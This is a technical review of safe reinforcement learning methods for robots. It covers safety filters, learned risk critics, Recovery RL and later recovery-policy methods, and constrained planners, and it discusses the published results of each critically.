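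Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a real silicone limb, where it had to keep the bending angle within 30°. They had trained it in a simulator whose typical error was about 15°. The limb stayed within bounds only after they raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative. They also warn that the system can get stuck if the task policy and the safety policy keep reversing each other's actions.

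### Making the smallest correction

When there is only one control and the estimated risk changes linearly with it, the smallest correction to an unsafe action can be calculated with a single division. With a neural-network critic and dozens of joints, finding that correction requires a search. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a fixed number of gradient steps to search for the nearest action that the critic accepts, and switches to a fallback policy if the search fails.

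Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a second network to output the corrected action directly. Their critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the system then does its best, which is the safety margin value with its sign reversed. The correcting network minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ max(0, harm(executed) + δ)

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises any action whose predicted harm is above −δ, so an action has to be safe by a margin of at least δ to avoid the penalty. If no action is safe, the second term is positive everywhere, and a large λ pushes the network towards the least harmful action. The filter therefore returns an action even when a strict projection would have no solution. But λ has to be large enough. At a quarter of the chosen value, almost every episode on a simple test system was unsafe.

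On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, the filter kept the robot out of protected areas in 99.95% of walking episodes, up from 80.4% without it, and retained 97% of the return. When the robot was also pushed, the filter raised the rate from 21.5% to 85.5%. In some of these episodes, the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. A simpler filter that treats the robot as a moving point reached 84.5% in the same test with a higher return, so the added complexity made little difference to safety there.

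### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

A robot may scuff a foot and fall several steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) presents a critic designed for such delayed failures, along with a filter that corrects actions as little as possible. Both were tested on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

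Their critic is a classifier trained without a Bellman equation. Each recorded state is labeled 1 if the episode continues for the next H steps without a failure, and 0 otherwise. A failure n steps away has weight 0.95ⁿ (0.28 at 25 steps), because the link between a state and a distant failure is less certain.

Labels alone would let the critic's score h jump from one step to the next, which makes it a poor guide for corrections. A temporal-consistency loss therefore penalises the critic on safe transitions when

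h(next) < h(now) − 0.5 ( h(now) − 0.5 )

The safety threshold is 0.5, and the score may lose at most half of its excess over that threshold in one step. For example, a score of 1.5 can fall to 1.0 but not to 0.8. The condition comes from control barrier functions, which keep a system safe by limiting how fast it can approach the edge of the safe set. A similar term on unsafe transitions penalises sharp rises in the score.

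Ju and colleagues train five such networks and average the two most pessimistic predictions. They also draw 80% of each training batch from unsafe examples, which makes the critic even more pessimistic.

The filter applies the temporal-consistency rule to the proposed action u₀. It approximates the critic near u₀ by a straight line with slope a, which turns the rule into a single condition, a·u ≥ c. The corrected action then has an exact formula:

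u = u₀ + a × max(0, c − a·u₀) / ( ‖a‖² + σ²/1000 )

Here σ measures how much the five networks disagree. With σ = 0, this is the calculation from the car example, where an excess risk of 0.15 and a slope of 0.05 give a correction of 3 m/s².

The correction gets weaker as the networks disagree more, which is surprising because they disagree most in unfamiliar states. The effect is usually small. With σ = 0.3, the correction shrinks by about 1% when the slope is 0.1. It shrinks by almost half when the slope is 0.01, but the correction would otherwise be very large there.

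The formula needs no search and is differentiable, so it can be part of the policy's training. Ju and colleagues add an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered action. This loss trains the policy to propose actions that need less correction. The rest of the training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

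The robot was trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in its actions or pushes twice as strong as in training. Ordinary PPO failed most of the time even when the action errors were infrequent. Adding a filter based on a learned barrier function helped, and the new method had the highest success rates overall.

They also pushed the robot and compared the critic's warnings with those of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. The robot takes 50 control steps per second.

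| Measure | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |

The new critic warns earlier and misses fewer failures, but it raises more false alarms. The accuracy figures don't fit the error rates. Error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% would imply an accuracy of at least 85%, so these rows can't all measure what their labels suggest.

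Ju and colleagues tried horizons (H) of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The filter reacted too late to strong disturbances when H was 1. At H = 50, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second, although the paper's list of settings gives H = 5.

They also compared two ways of predicting an action's effect. One used a state critic to evaluate the next state predicted by the simulator's standard physics model. The other used a state-action critic, which needs no model. The state-action critic did better under pushes because the robot's actual dynamics differed from the standard model, whereas this critic had learned from real outcomes under varied physics. In one episode on uneven ground, the model-based safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 while the value at the state the robot actually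 reached stayed close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. Under frequent action errors, the state critic with the model did better, probably because the action is one of the state-action critic's inputs.

### When the environment receives a different action

Every filter complicates the policy's training, because the training algorithm has to record either the proposed action or the executed one with the outcome. In the car example, the policy proposes +1 and the car executes −2, so the reward and the next state result from braking.

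*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording the executed action rather than the proposed one, since otherwise the reward critic would credit outcomes to actions that were never taken. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, show that recording the proposed action is also consistent if the filter is treated as part of the environment. For example, the command "accelerate at 1" then makes the car brake at 2. They prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. Thananjeyan and colleagues also record the proposed action.

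Mixing the two causes problems. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on +1, so its value for that proposal is a guess. Recorded proposals go out of date when the filter changes, as a learned filter does throughout training, but the outcome of an executed action stays valid.

Both approaches lose information. The filter changes proposals of +1, 0 and −1 to −2, so all three have the same outcome. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, and the policy gets no signal to brake. If the filter is part of the policy, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient is zero. The problem is milder in practice when the filter is part of the environment, because a learned critic never gives the proposals exactly the same value.

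One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Another is to put the correction directly into the policy's loss, as Ju and colleagues do with their anticipation loss. The direct loss has no effect once the proposed action reaches the edge of the allowed set, even if a better action lies further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that predicts future corrections and can move the policy's proposals further inside the set.

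They tested these options on balancing a pendulum, flying a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. For deterministic policies without remedies, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better than treating it as part of the policy, which failed to converge in several runs. With remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or beat the other approach but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For stochastic policies whose critic estimates the value of states only, the two approaches give identical updates.

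A designer could avoid these complications by training without a filter and adding one afterwards, but then the policy never learns how the filter will respond. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy can keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the system oscillates between the proposals and the corrections. The paper proves that training with a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that leave the largest possible safe set, does not reduce final performance.

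Training a policy through a learned filter helps, even though the filter is imperfect. When Zhang and colleagues removed this training step on a simulated driving task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), a simulated spaceship gradually learned the filter's manoeuvres for avoiding walls and needed fewer corrections. However, a policy can come to rely on its filter, so a low failure rate with the filter on does not show that the policy would be safe without it.

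## How is a recovery trajectory planned?

Replacing one action is often not enough to avoid failure. A car at 10 m/s with 10.5 m to the wall has to brake for 20 steps in a row, and a gripper wedged between two blocks may have to stop, rise and back out. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed Recovery RL for cases like these. One version learns a recovery policy, and the other plans each recovery with a learned dynamics model. Much of the later work on recovery builds on this method or criticizes it.

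### Two policies and a recovery set

Recovery RL trains its task policy only for reward and its recovery policy only to lower the risk critic's estimate. The recovery set contains every state-action pair whose estimated risk exceeds the limit ε. At each training step, the task policy proposes an action, and the agent executes it unless that action and the current state form a pair in the recovery set. In that case, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead. It then stores the outcome and updates the critic and both policies.

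The recovery policy stays in control only while the task policy keeps proposing actions in the recovery set. A recovery therefore has no explicit start or end marker and can last one step or many.

Before task training starts, the critic and the recovery policy train on data from staged failures. These data don't need to include demonstrations of the task. For the two navigation layouts, 8,000 transitions were enough, of which 455 and 778, respectively, contained failures. The data for a surgical robot that worked from camera images had 6,000 transitions with 649 failures.

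During training, the agent keeps two datasets that record different actions. The dataset for the critic and the recovery policy holds the executed action, because the critic has to learn what actions do. The dataset for the task policy holds the proposed action, paired with the outcome of the executed one, which is called action relabelling. Suppose the task policy proposes moving left into a block, and the recovery policy lifts the gripper instead. Without relabelling, the task policy would learn only about lifting and could keep proposing "left". When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling from the block-lifting task, the agent rarely completed it.

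Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that the task policy will keep improving. Their argument assumes that the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining, but Recovery RL continues to train both.

### Following the critic or searching in a model

The model-free recovery policy is a neural network that outputs one action for each state. Training shifts that action in the direction that lowers the critic's risk estimate, so the output ends up close to the action with the lowest predicted risk. The policy needs no dynamics model and runs almost instantly, but it depends entirely on how the critic's estimate varies with the action in the current state.

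The model-based version has no recovery network. It uses model predictive control to find the action sequence that minimises

Q_risk(s₀, a₀) + Q_risk(s₁, a₁) + … + Q_risk(s_H, a_H)

where s₀ is the current state and the dynamics model predicts the others. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 400 sequences per round, a refit to the best 40, and five rounds. The horizon H is 5 steps in the navigation layouts, 10 in the maze seen through images, and 15 in the ordinary maze and both block-lifting tasks. At H = 15, the planner examines 2,000 sequences and about 30,000 predicted steps to choose a single action. For tasks without images, the dynamics model is a set of five neural networks that each predict a distribution over next states. For images, it is a world model.

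The agent is certain to execute only the first action of a plan. The task policy then proposes another action, and the planner acts again only if that action is also too risky.

The first term of the sum would be enough if the critic perfectly estimated risk under the best possible behaviour, because it would already account for the best continuation. The real critic estimates the risk of the policy that runs, including its poor recoveries, and it makes errors. A longer rollout can find a recovery that the current policy would have missed. It also adds up estimates from many states, so a single underestimate has less influence. But the dynamics model also has errors, and a search through 2,000 sequences is likely to find some whose risk the critic badly underestimates.

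### Counting one failure several times

The risk at each step already includes the risk of failing later, so the planner's sum counts the same future failure again at every step before it and is not a probability of failure.

Two invented plans for a gripper among blocks can serve as an example. For simplicity, the critic has no discount, its predictions assume that the plan is followed, and a rollout ends when a block topples.

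| Plan | Chance of toppling a block | Average risk at steps 0 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out at once | 20%, at step 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| Wait, then lift out | 10%, at step 5 | 0.1 at every step | 0.6 |

The planner pulls out at once, although doing so is twice as likely to topple a block, because the sum includes the early failure twice and the late one six times. If the second plan were certain to topple a block, its sum would be 6. Discounting shrinks the difference without reversing it. With γ = 0.85, the value that the model-based version used for block lifting, the sums are 0.37 for pulling out at once and 0.42 for the second plan.

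The ranking depends on how the rollout handles the steps after a failure. If it continues and a toppled block stays toppled, the critic outputs 1 at every later step. The first plan then scores 1.2, and the planner correctly chooses to wait. Without a discount, every failure would count six times no matter when it happens, and the sum would rank plans by their probability of failure. The published objective has no rule for the steps after a predicted failure, and because episodes end at a failure, the dynamics model has little data on what happens afterward.

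Counting the same risk repeatedly often doesn't change the choice, because a plan that is less risky at every step has the lower sum either way. Choosing the lower sum can give the wrong plan when one option has a short, larger danger and the other a long, smaller one. It then tends to favour getting out of danger quickly, which is a reasonable bias when the critic is too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A planner could avoid the repetition by adding up the chance of a *first* failure at each step and using the critic only once, as a terminal value.

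### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on two navigation layouts, a maze, the maze seen through images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. In the second of these, another arm also moved in and out of the workspace. They ran every method ten times on each task and scored it by

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

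counted over all of training. This measure is harsh on the first few failures. An agent with 99 successes and no failures scores 100, and a single failure halves that. It leaves out the staged failures in the pretraining data.

The comparison methods included a fixed penalty for failure, several Lagrangian methods and SQRL, the resampling method. All used the same base algorithm, and four of them shared Recovery RL's pretrained critic, so the comparison with those four mainly tests how each method uses a risk estimate. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of task completions to safety failures was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The other methods often completed the task about as many times but had far more safety failures. Recovery RL was also less sensitive to its risk limit than the others were to the size of their penalties.

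In the navigation and maze tasks, both versions of Recovery RL did well. In the two block-lifting tasks, the version that planned clearly outperformed every earlier method, and the model-free version did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for errors in the critic. This is plausible, but none of their experiments tested it by varying the critic's error while keeping the rest fixed.

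Some of the planner's advantage may also come from starting recovery earlier, because the two versions were tuned separately. For block lifting, the planner's settings of γ = 0.85 and a limit of 0.35 give six steps of warning before a failure that is certain, compared with four for the model-free version. With the moving arm, the planner had eight steps and the model-free version had six.

On the surgical robot, a da Vinci Research Kit, the instrument had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times better than the next best method, with three runs per method. This is evidence for using separate task and recovery policies, but the experiment didn't test planned recovery because only the model-free version ran on the robot.

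### Late recovery and missed detection

Recovery RL may fail because its critic did not detect the danger or because the recovery policy did not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted the failures that happened while the recovery policy was in control.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block from among others | 95% | 98% |
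| The same, with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot seen through images | 0% | Not run |

On the surgical robot, every failure was a missed detection. The critic rated the action that led to failure as safe, so the recovery policy never took over, and a better planner would not have helped. Missed detections also accounted for most of the planning version's failures with the moving obstacle.

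In ordinary block lifting, almost every failure came after the alarm. These failures include cases where the alarm came too late, so they cannot all be blamed on the recovery policy. For example, if a car's filter takes over at 9.5 m, the car crashes even if the filter brakes fully. Distinguishing late alarms from recovery errors would require restarting from the moment of takeover and checking whether any sequence of actions could have prevented the failure.

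Given the high percentages, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could be used to alert a human supervisor instead where recovery is hard to learn. This would work only if the alarm came early enough for a person to react. With the planner's settings for block lifting, a failure that is certain to happen is at most six steps away when the alarm is raised.

### When the two policies push in opposite directions

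Wang and colleagues train their method, TU-Recovery, in three stages. The first trains a critic to estimate a random policy's risk. The second trains the recovery policy, whose reward at each step is the negative of the critic's estimate. "TU" stands for task-unaware, because these two stages use no task reward.

The second stage is closely related to Recovery RL's planner. A reinforcement learner maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, so this recovery policy minimises a discounted sum of risk estimates along its path. It therefore counts the same risk repeatedly, as the planner does, but it searches during training, so choosing an action afterwards takes a single pass through a network.

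In the third stage, while the robot was learning its task, Wang and colleagues noticed that the two policies could work against each other. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy moves the robot towards the obstacle until the risk is too high. The recovery policy backs the robot away, the risk drops, and the task policy moves it forward again. The robot can stay at the edge of the recovery set indefinitely, sometimes even after training has converged. If the obstacle is behind the robot, both policies move it in the same direction and learning speeds up.

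Their remedy is a bonus for the task policy:

bonus = α × f(risk) × (proposed action · recovery action)

The factor f rises from 0 to 1 as the risk approaches the limit. The dot product is positive when the two actions point the same way and negative when they oppose each other, so near an obstacle, the task policy learns to steer away by itself. The formula has two weaknesses. For a given direction, the bonus is largest for the most forceful action, even if the recovery policy would move gently. The bonus is also available only in danger, so a policy could in principle return to danger to collect it.

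Wang and colleagues tested two versions of f. During training, the bonus hardly changed the average ratio of reward to collision cost, which rose from 2.56 to 2.67 or 2.68. The benefit was clearer when they switched recovery off and tested the task policies alone:

| How the task policy was trained | Reward | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without recovery | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| With recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 |
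| With recovery and bonus, first version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| With recovery and bonus, second version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Training with recovery alone halved the later collision cost, so the task policy had learned to act somewhat more safely from being interrupted. A robot trained with only the bonus became safer gradually, so it still needed the recovery policy to keep it safe in the meantime.

### Scoring the recovery policy

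Recovery can also start too early because the agent is bad at its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares such an agent to a learner driver who has run off several narrow roads and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the learner could keep practising on those roads as long as the expert could still save the car.

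They therefore train the critic to estimate the recovery policy's risk. They say Recovery RL's critic measures the task policy's risk, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues define it for the task and recovery policies combined. Under either definition, the estimate depends partly on an untrained task policy.

Their dead ends are what earlier sections called doomed states. Suppose outcomes are deterministic and every doomed state leads to a failure within H steps. Under the best possible recovery policy, a safe state has a risk of 0, a doomed state has a risk of at least γᴴ⁻¹, and an action that leads to a doomed state has a risk of at least γᴴ. A filter that allows only actions with a risk below γᴴ therefore keeps the agent out of every doomed state and blocks no other actions.

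The proof assumes an exact critic and a perfect recovery policy. For the car at 10 m/s, H is 20. The limit is then 0.36 with γ = 0.95, which is well above a neural network's ordinary error, but 0.012 with γ = 0.8, which is well within it.

Zhang and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on two million stored transitions, half from an ordinary learner and half from random actions, and kept only the last 100 steps before each failure. Recovery RL used only 20,000 transitions for block lifting. The critic learns from the safer actions in the data without estimating the risk of actions that never occur there. The recovery policy may try such actions, because in some states every recorded action led to a failure and an unrecorded one has a better chance of avoiding it. The critic and the recovery policy stay fixed while the agent learns its task, so the task policy learns in a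 stable environment.

They compared the method with Recovery RL on five simulated navigation tasks:

| Task | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: dead-end avoidance | Training failures: Recovery RL | Training failures: dead-end avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazards | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 |
| Varied hazards | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 |
| Point robot, more hazards | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| Car robot, more hazards | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
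| Four-legged robot, more hazards | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

With the point robot, an ordinary learner failed 12,375 times and earned slightly less reward than dead-end avoidance did. Dead-end avoidance improved on Recovery RL mostly in reward, because Recovery RL's recovery policy took over so often that the agent learned little about the task. Safety improved less consistently. With dead-end avoidance, the four-legged robot failed more often during training than with Recovery RL, and the trained car policy failed in 9.1% of test episodes, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

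The trained critic and recovery policy also work with task policies that learned without them. They prevented all failures in 500 test episodes when added to an unprotected policy for the point robot, and took over on 28% of steps. Recovery RL's pair took over on 55% of steps, and 12% of its episodes still ended in failure. With the four-legged robot, even the better pair was in control 78% of the time, so the recovery policy did much of the walking.

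These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who got their worst results from a critic based on the recovery policy's own risk. But Wang and colleagues compared that critic with one based on a random policy's risk, while Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with Recovery RL's critic. The large, varied dataset may also have made the estimate more accurate. An estimate of a recovery policy's own risk is useful only if it is accurate and the policy performs as well in practice as it did in training.

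Two papers from 2026 make the recovery policy part of the definition of safety in other ways. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, a state is recoverable if a backup policy can, with high probability, return the system within N steps to a set of states already known to be safe. Recovery RL's planner has no such requirement, so it may choose a plan that only delays failure until after step H. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* trains a critic on rollouts of the recovery policy, with a loss that penalizes overly optimistic estimates more than overly pessimistic ones. It also prevents the critic from classifying a state as recoverable if the robot is already violating its safety margin there.

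### Reusing recoveries that worked

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) describes an agent that stores recovery actions that worked, so it can recover without a planner or trial and error. The method uses a hand-designed danger signal between 0 and 1, based for example on the distance to an obstacle or the tilt of a block. Whenever an action brings the signal from above 0.5 to below it, the agent saves the action, a few features of the state and the reward.

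K-means clustering groups the saved cases by similarity. In a dangerous state, the agent looks up the matching group. If the policy's proposed action is in that group, the agent executes it. Otherwise it takes the stored action that earned the most reward.

Adding this memory to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, reduced training failures on all six tasks. The figures below are relative to the method that failed most on each task.

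| Task | TRPO | TRPO with stored recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Pushing a box | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Avoiding moving traps | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Pushing a tall block with an arm | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Turning an egg in a robot hand | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The memory holds single actions. If a recovery takes ten steps, the agent stores only the last action, which crosses the threshold, and not the nine that led to it. This suits a robot that can step away from a trap, but it would not work for a car that needs 20 steps of braking. The agent also ranks the stored actions by reward rather than by how much danger they removed.

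More recent methods store whole recoveries as demonstrations. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) improve a robot arm's existing skills through further training. Their world model simulates the task policy for a few steps and adds up the predicted failures, giving later ones less weight. If the total is too high, control passes to a recovery policy trained on 120 scripted demonstrations of escaping from near-failures.

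In separate experiments, Li and colleagues also replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched in the same world model, and replaced their failure predictor with Recovery RL's critic. The table shows how many episodes included a failure during a million steps of further training.

| Simulated task | Learned recovery | Planned recovery | Recovery RL's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,112 | 1,251 |
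| Hitting a ball within bounds | 879 | 2,023 | 1,687 |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 3,753 | 4,234 |
| Pushing past a vase | 1,915 | 2,229 | 2,175 |

Here the learned recovery policy beat the planner, the reverse of the block-lifting result in Recovery RL. The two experiments are hard to compare because the planners chose actions differently. Thananjeyan and colleagues' planner searched for the least risky sequence of actions. Li and colleagues' planner discarded sequences above a risk limit and chose the remaining one with the highest expected reward, so its objective didn't reward moving further from danger than the limit required. It also had no access to the demonstrations. The difference between the learned policy and the planner was largest with the rolling ball, whose motion is hard to predict. In the vase task, it was smaller than the variation between runs.

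On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues' full method reduced failures by 73% compared with the same learning algorithm without failure prediction or recovery, over three tasks with 50 training episodes each. Collecting the demonstrations took a person 30 to 60 minutes per task. *SEVI* (2026) follows a similar approach, using 200 recoveries that a person steered by remote control near the limits of safe operation. Its training rewards low predicted risk but also keeps the recovery policy close to the demonstrated actions, so that the policy does not drift towards untested actions that the critic may wrongly rate as safe.

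### When recovery itself is unreliable

All these methods assume that handing over control helps. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it often does not. Its simulated robots hand over control to a pretrained recovery policy when they move too far from an upright pose. The limit is set by hand and widens during training. For Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of the handovers ended in a fall.

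On the Ant task, an agent trained with ordinary PPO and no recovery policy fell about 37,600 times during training, while one trained with a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO fell about 52,000 times and earned less reward. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the task policy keeps returning to states where recovery fails and never learns to avoid them. On a two-legged robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as no recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it in training.

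They also blame relabelling. Recovery RL's original algorithm can learn from actions chosen by any policy, whereas PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy. Their method therefore leaves recovery steps out of the policy's update but still counts the rewards that follow. The objection is convincing where an algorithm treats the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own, but weaker for relabelling, which records the action the task policy proposed. If handover depends only on the state, as in these tests, the outcome is the same whatever the task policy proposed, so the relabelled steps should add noise to the update but no consistent bias.

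On Ant, the biggest improvement came from having the task policy imitate the recovery policy's actions, using only recoveries that succeeded. The full method had 866 falls and reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without imitation reached it in at most two. The trained policy also kept most of its skill when recovery was switched off.

Compared with PPO, the method reduced falls during task training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on the three robots. When Daneshmand and colleagues included falls from training the recovery policies, the factors dropped to 21, 2 and 2.8. They rise again if several training runs use the same recovery policy.

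## How does a planner use safety values to choose ordinary task actions?

The recovery planners in the previous section start only after an alarm, and Recovery RL's planner ignores the task while it runs. A planner can instead consider reward and danger together in every plan, so that a car slows down early because the slower plan is the best one it is allowed to choose. This takes a dynamics model, a reward critic and a safety critic. At each step, the planner solves

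maximise r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ V_reward(s_H)

subject to c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_{H−1} + γᴴ V_safety(s_H) ≤ d

The model predicts the states, rewards and costs for H steps. The two terminal values account for later steps, and d is the limit on cost or risk. As in ordinary MPC, the controller executes the first action and then plans again.

If V_safety is a risk critic, and a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the rollout, then the left side of the constraint is the discounted probability of failure. It counts each failure once because the critic appears only at the last step. If V_safety is instead a safety margin value, the constraint requires every predicted state to have a positive margin and V_safety(s_H) to be nonnegative.

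### Two plans

Suppose the planner has two candidates and a limit of 0.1. The terminal risks below are already discounted.

| Plan | Predicted return | Cost within the horizon | Terminal risk | Allowed without terminal safety value? | Allowed with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

Without the terminal safety value, both plans appear perfectly safe, so the planner chooses A for its higher return. Adding the terminal value brings A's total to 0.6, which is over the limit, so the planner chooses B.

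Some planners subtract a penalty, weighted by λ, from the return instead of setting a limit. Plan A scores 10 − 0.6λ and plan B scores 7 − 0.05λ, so the planner chooses B only if λ is above about 5.5. If A's return were 20, λ would have to be above about 24. A large enough return can therefore outweigh the penalty for any fixed λ, whereas a limit excludes every plan that exceeds it, regardless of return.

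The same thing happens with a car that is 12.5 m from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and planning five steps of 0.1 seconds. If it earns reward for distance covered, it will coast for all five steps, because the plan ends 7.5 m from the wall, before any collision. Its stopping distance is 10 m, so the final margin is −2.5 m. If the final margin has to be positive and the car can only coast or brake fully, the best plan is to coast for two steps and then brake for three, which leaves a margin of 0.5 m.

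### How far ahead to plan

A longer horizon makes the planner rely more on the model and less on the critics. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound for the version without a safety constraint. Compared with the best possible policy, the planner loses at most

2/(1 − γᴴ) × [ M(H) + ε_p/2 + γᴴ ε_v ]

Here ε_v is the reward critic's largest error, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan. M(H) is the effect of the model's errors:

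M(H) = ε_m × ( R_max × Σ tγᵗ + γᴴ H V_max ), with the sum running from t = 0 to H − 1

R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and value. ε_m limits how far the model's probability for any set of next states can be from the true probability. As the horizon gets longer, M(H) inside the square brackets grows because the model's errors accumulate, and the critic's error term shrinks because of the discount.

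The factor in front of the brackets also shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a largest value of 100, the full bound multiplies the critic's error by 198 at H = 1, by 19 at H = 10 and by 3 at H = 50. It multiplies the model's error by 19,800 at every horizon, because the growth of M(H) and the shrinking factor cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, a shorter horizon doesn't tighten the bound unless the search gets worse as H grows.

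The bound is more useful for deciding whether to plan at all. Sikchi and colleagues compare the planner with a policy that follows the critic one step at a time. Planning reduces the effect of the critic's error but adds the model's error, so it helps when the critic is less accurate than the model. They expect this to be common when the agent has little data.

In practice, two things limit the horizon H. A real model's error varies across states, and longer rollouts are more likely to reach states where the model has no data. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with H, so the search is more likely to miss good plans.

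The bound is about reward, but a simple argument gives a similar trade-off for the predicted risk of a fixed plan. The model and the real system behave differently at some point in H steps with a probability of at most Hε_m. If they never differ, the only remaining error is the safety critic's, reduced by γᴴ. The total error is therefore at most Hε_m + γᴴε_c, where ε_c is the safety critic's largest error. With ε_m = 0.005, ε_c = 0.2 and γ = 0.8:

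| Horizon | Error from the model | Error from the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

If the limit is 0.1, a plan with a predicted risk of zero could still have a true risk above the limit at a horizon of 1 or 20, but not at 5 or 10. The critic's error shrinks this quickly only because γ is low, which also means the critic gives almost no weight to distant failures. With γ = 0.99, the critic would still contribute 0.18 to the total error after ten steps.

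### A safe planner without a terminal safety value

Sikchi and colleagues' method, LOOP, trains its reward critic with a standard model-free algorithm and plans only when choosing an action, so it doesn't have to run a search for every critic update. The safe variant, safeLOOP, predicts each plan's cost with several learned models and requires the highest prediction to stay below the limit.

safeLOOP counts cost only within the horizon. It has a terminal value for reward but none for safety, so it would accept plan A. Even so, in two simulated navigation tasks it reached higher rewards than three model-free safe-learning methods, with similar or better safety and far less data. An H-step check may be enough for a slow robot that can stop or turn within H steps.

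In a third test, a simulated radio-controlled car had to drive around a circle at a target speed. Planners without a terminal reward value never learned to drift, because drifting requires planning beyond their horizon. safeLOOP learned to drift and had the fewest violations during training. This shows the terminal reward value matters, but there was no matching test of a terminal safety value.

### Searching harder finds more of the critic's mistakes

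A planner picks the best-looking plan out of hundreds, which favours plans that look good because of an error.

Suppose 500 candidate plans all have a true risk of 0.3 and the limit is 0.1. The critic's estimates are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each plan then has a 0.6% chance of being estimated below the limit. The chance that at least one plan passes is 12% if the planner checks 20 plans and 96% if it checks all 500. Real errors are not independent, since similar plans get similar estimates. This can make the problem worse for the cross-entropy method, which samples its next round around the plans that scored best and so concentrates on the region where the critic is wrong.

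The model's errors have the same effect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The problem is most serious for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. Younger (2026) points out in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that such an agent never tries the actions it is wrong about, so nothing corrects the prediction.

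One remedy is to take the most pessimistic of several estimates, as safeLOOP does with its models. In the example, adding a second critic with independent errors would lower the chance that at least one of the 500 plans falsely passes from 96% to about 2%. Critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is smaller.

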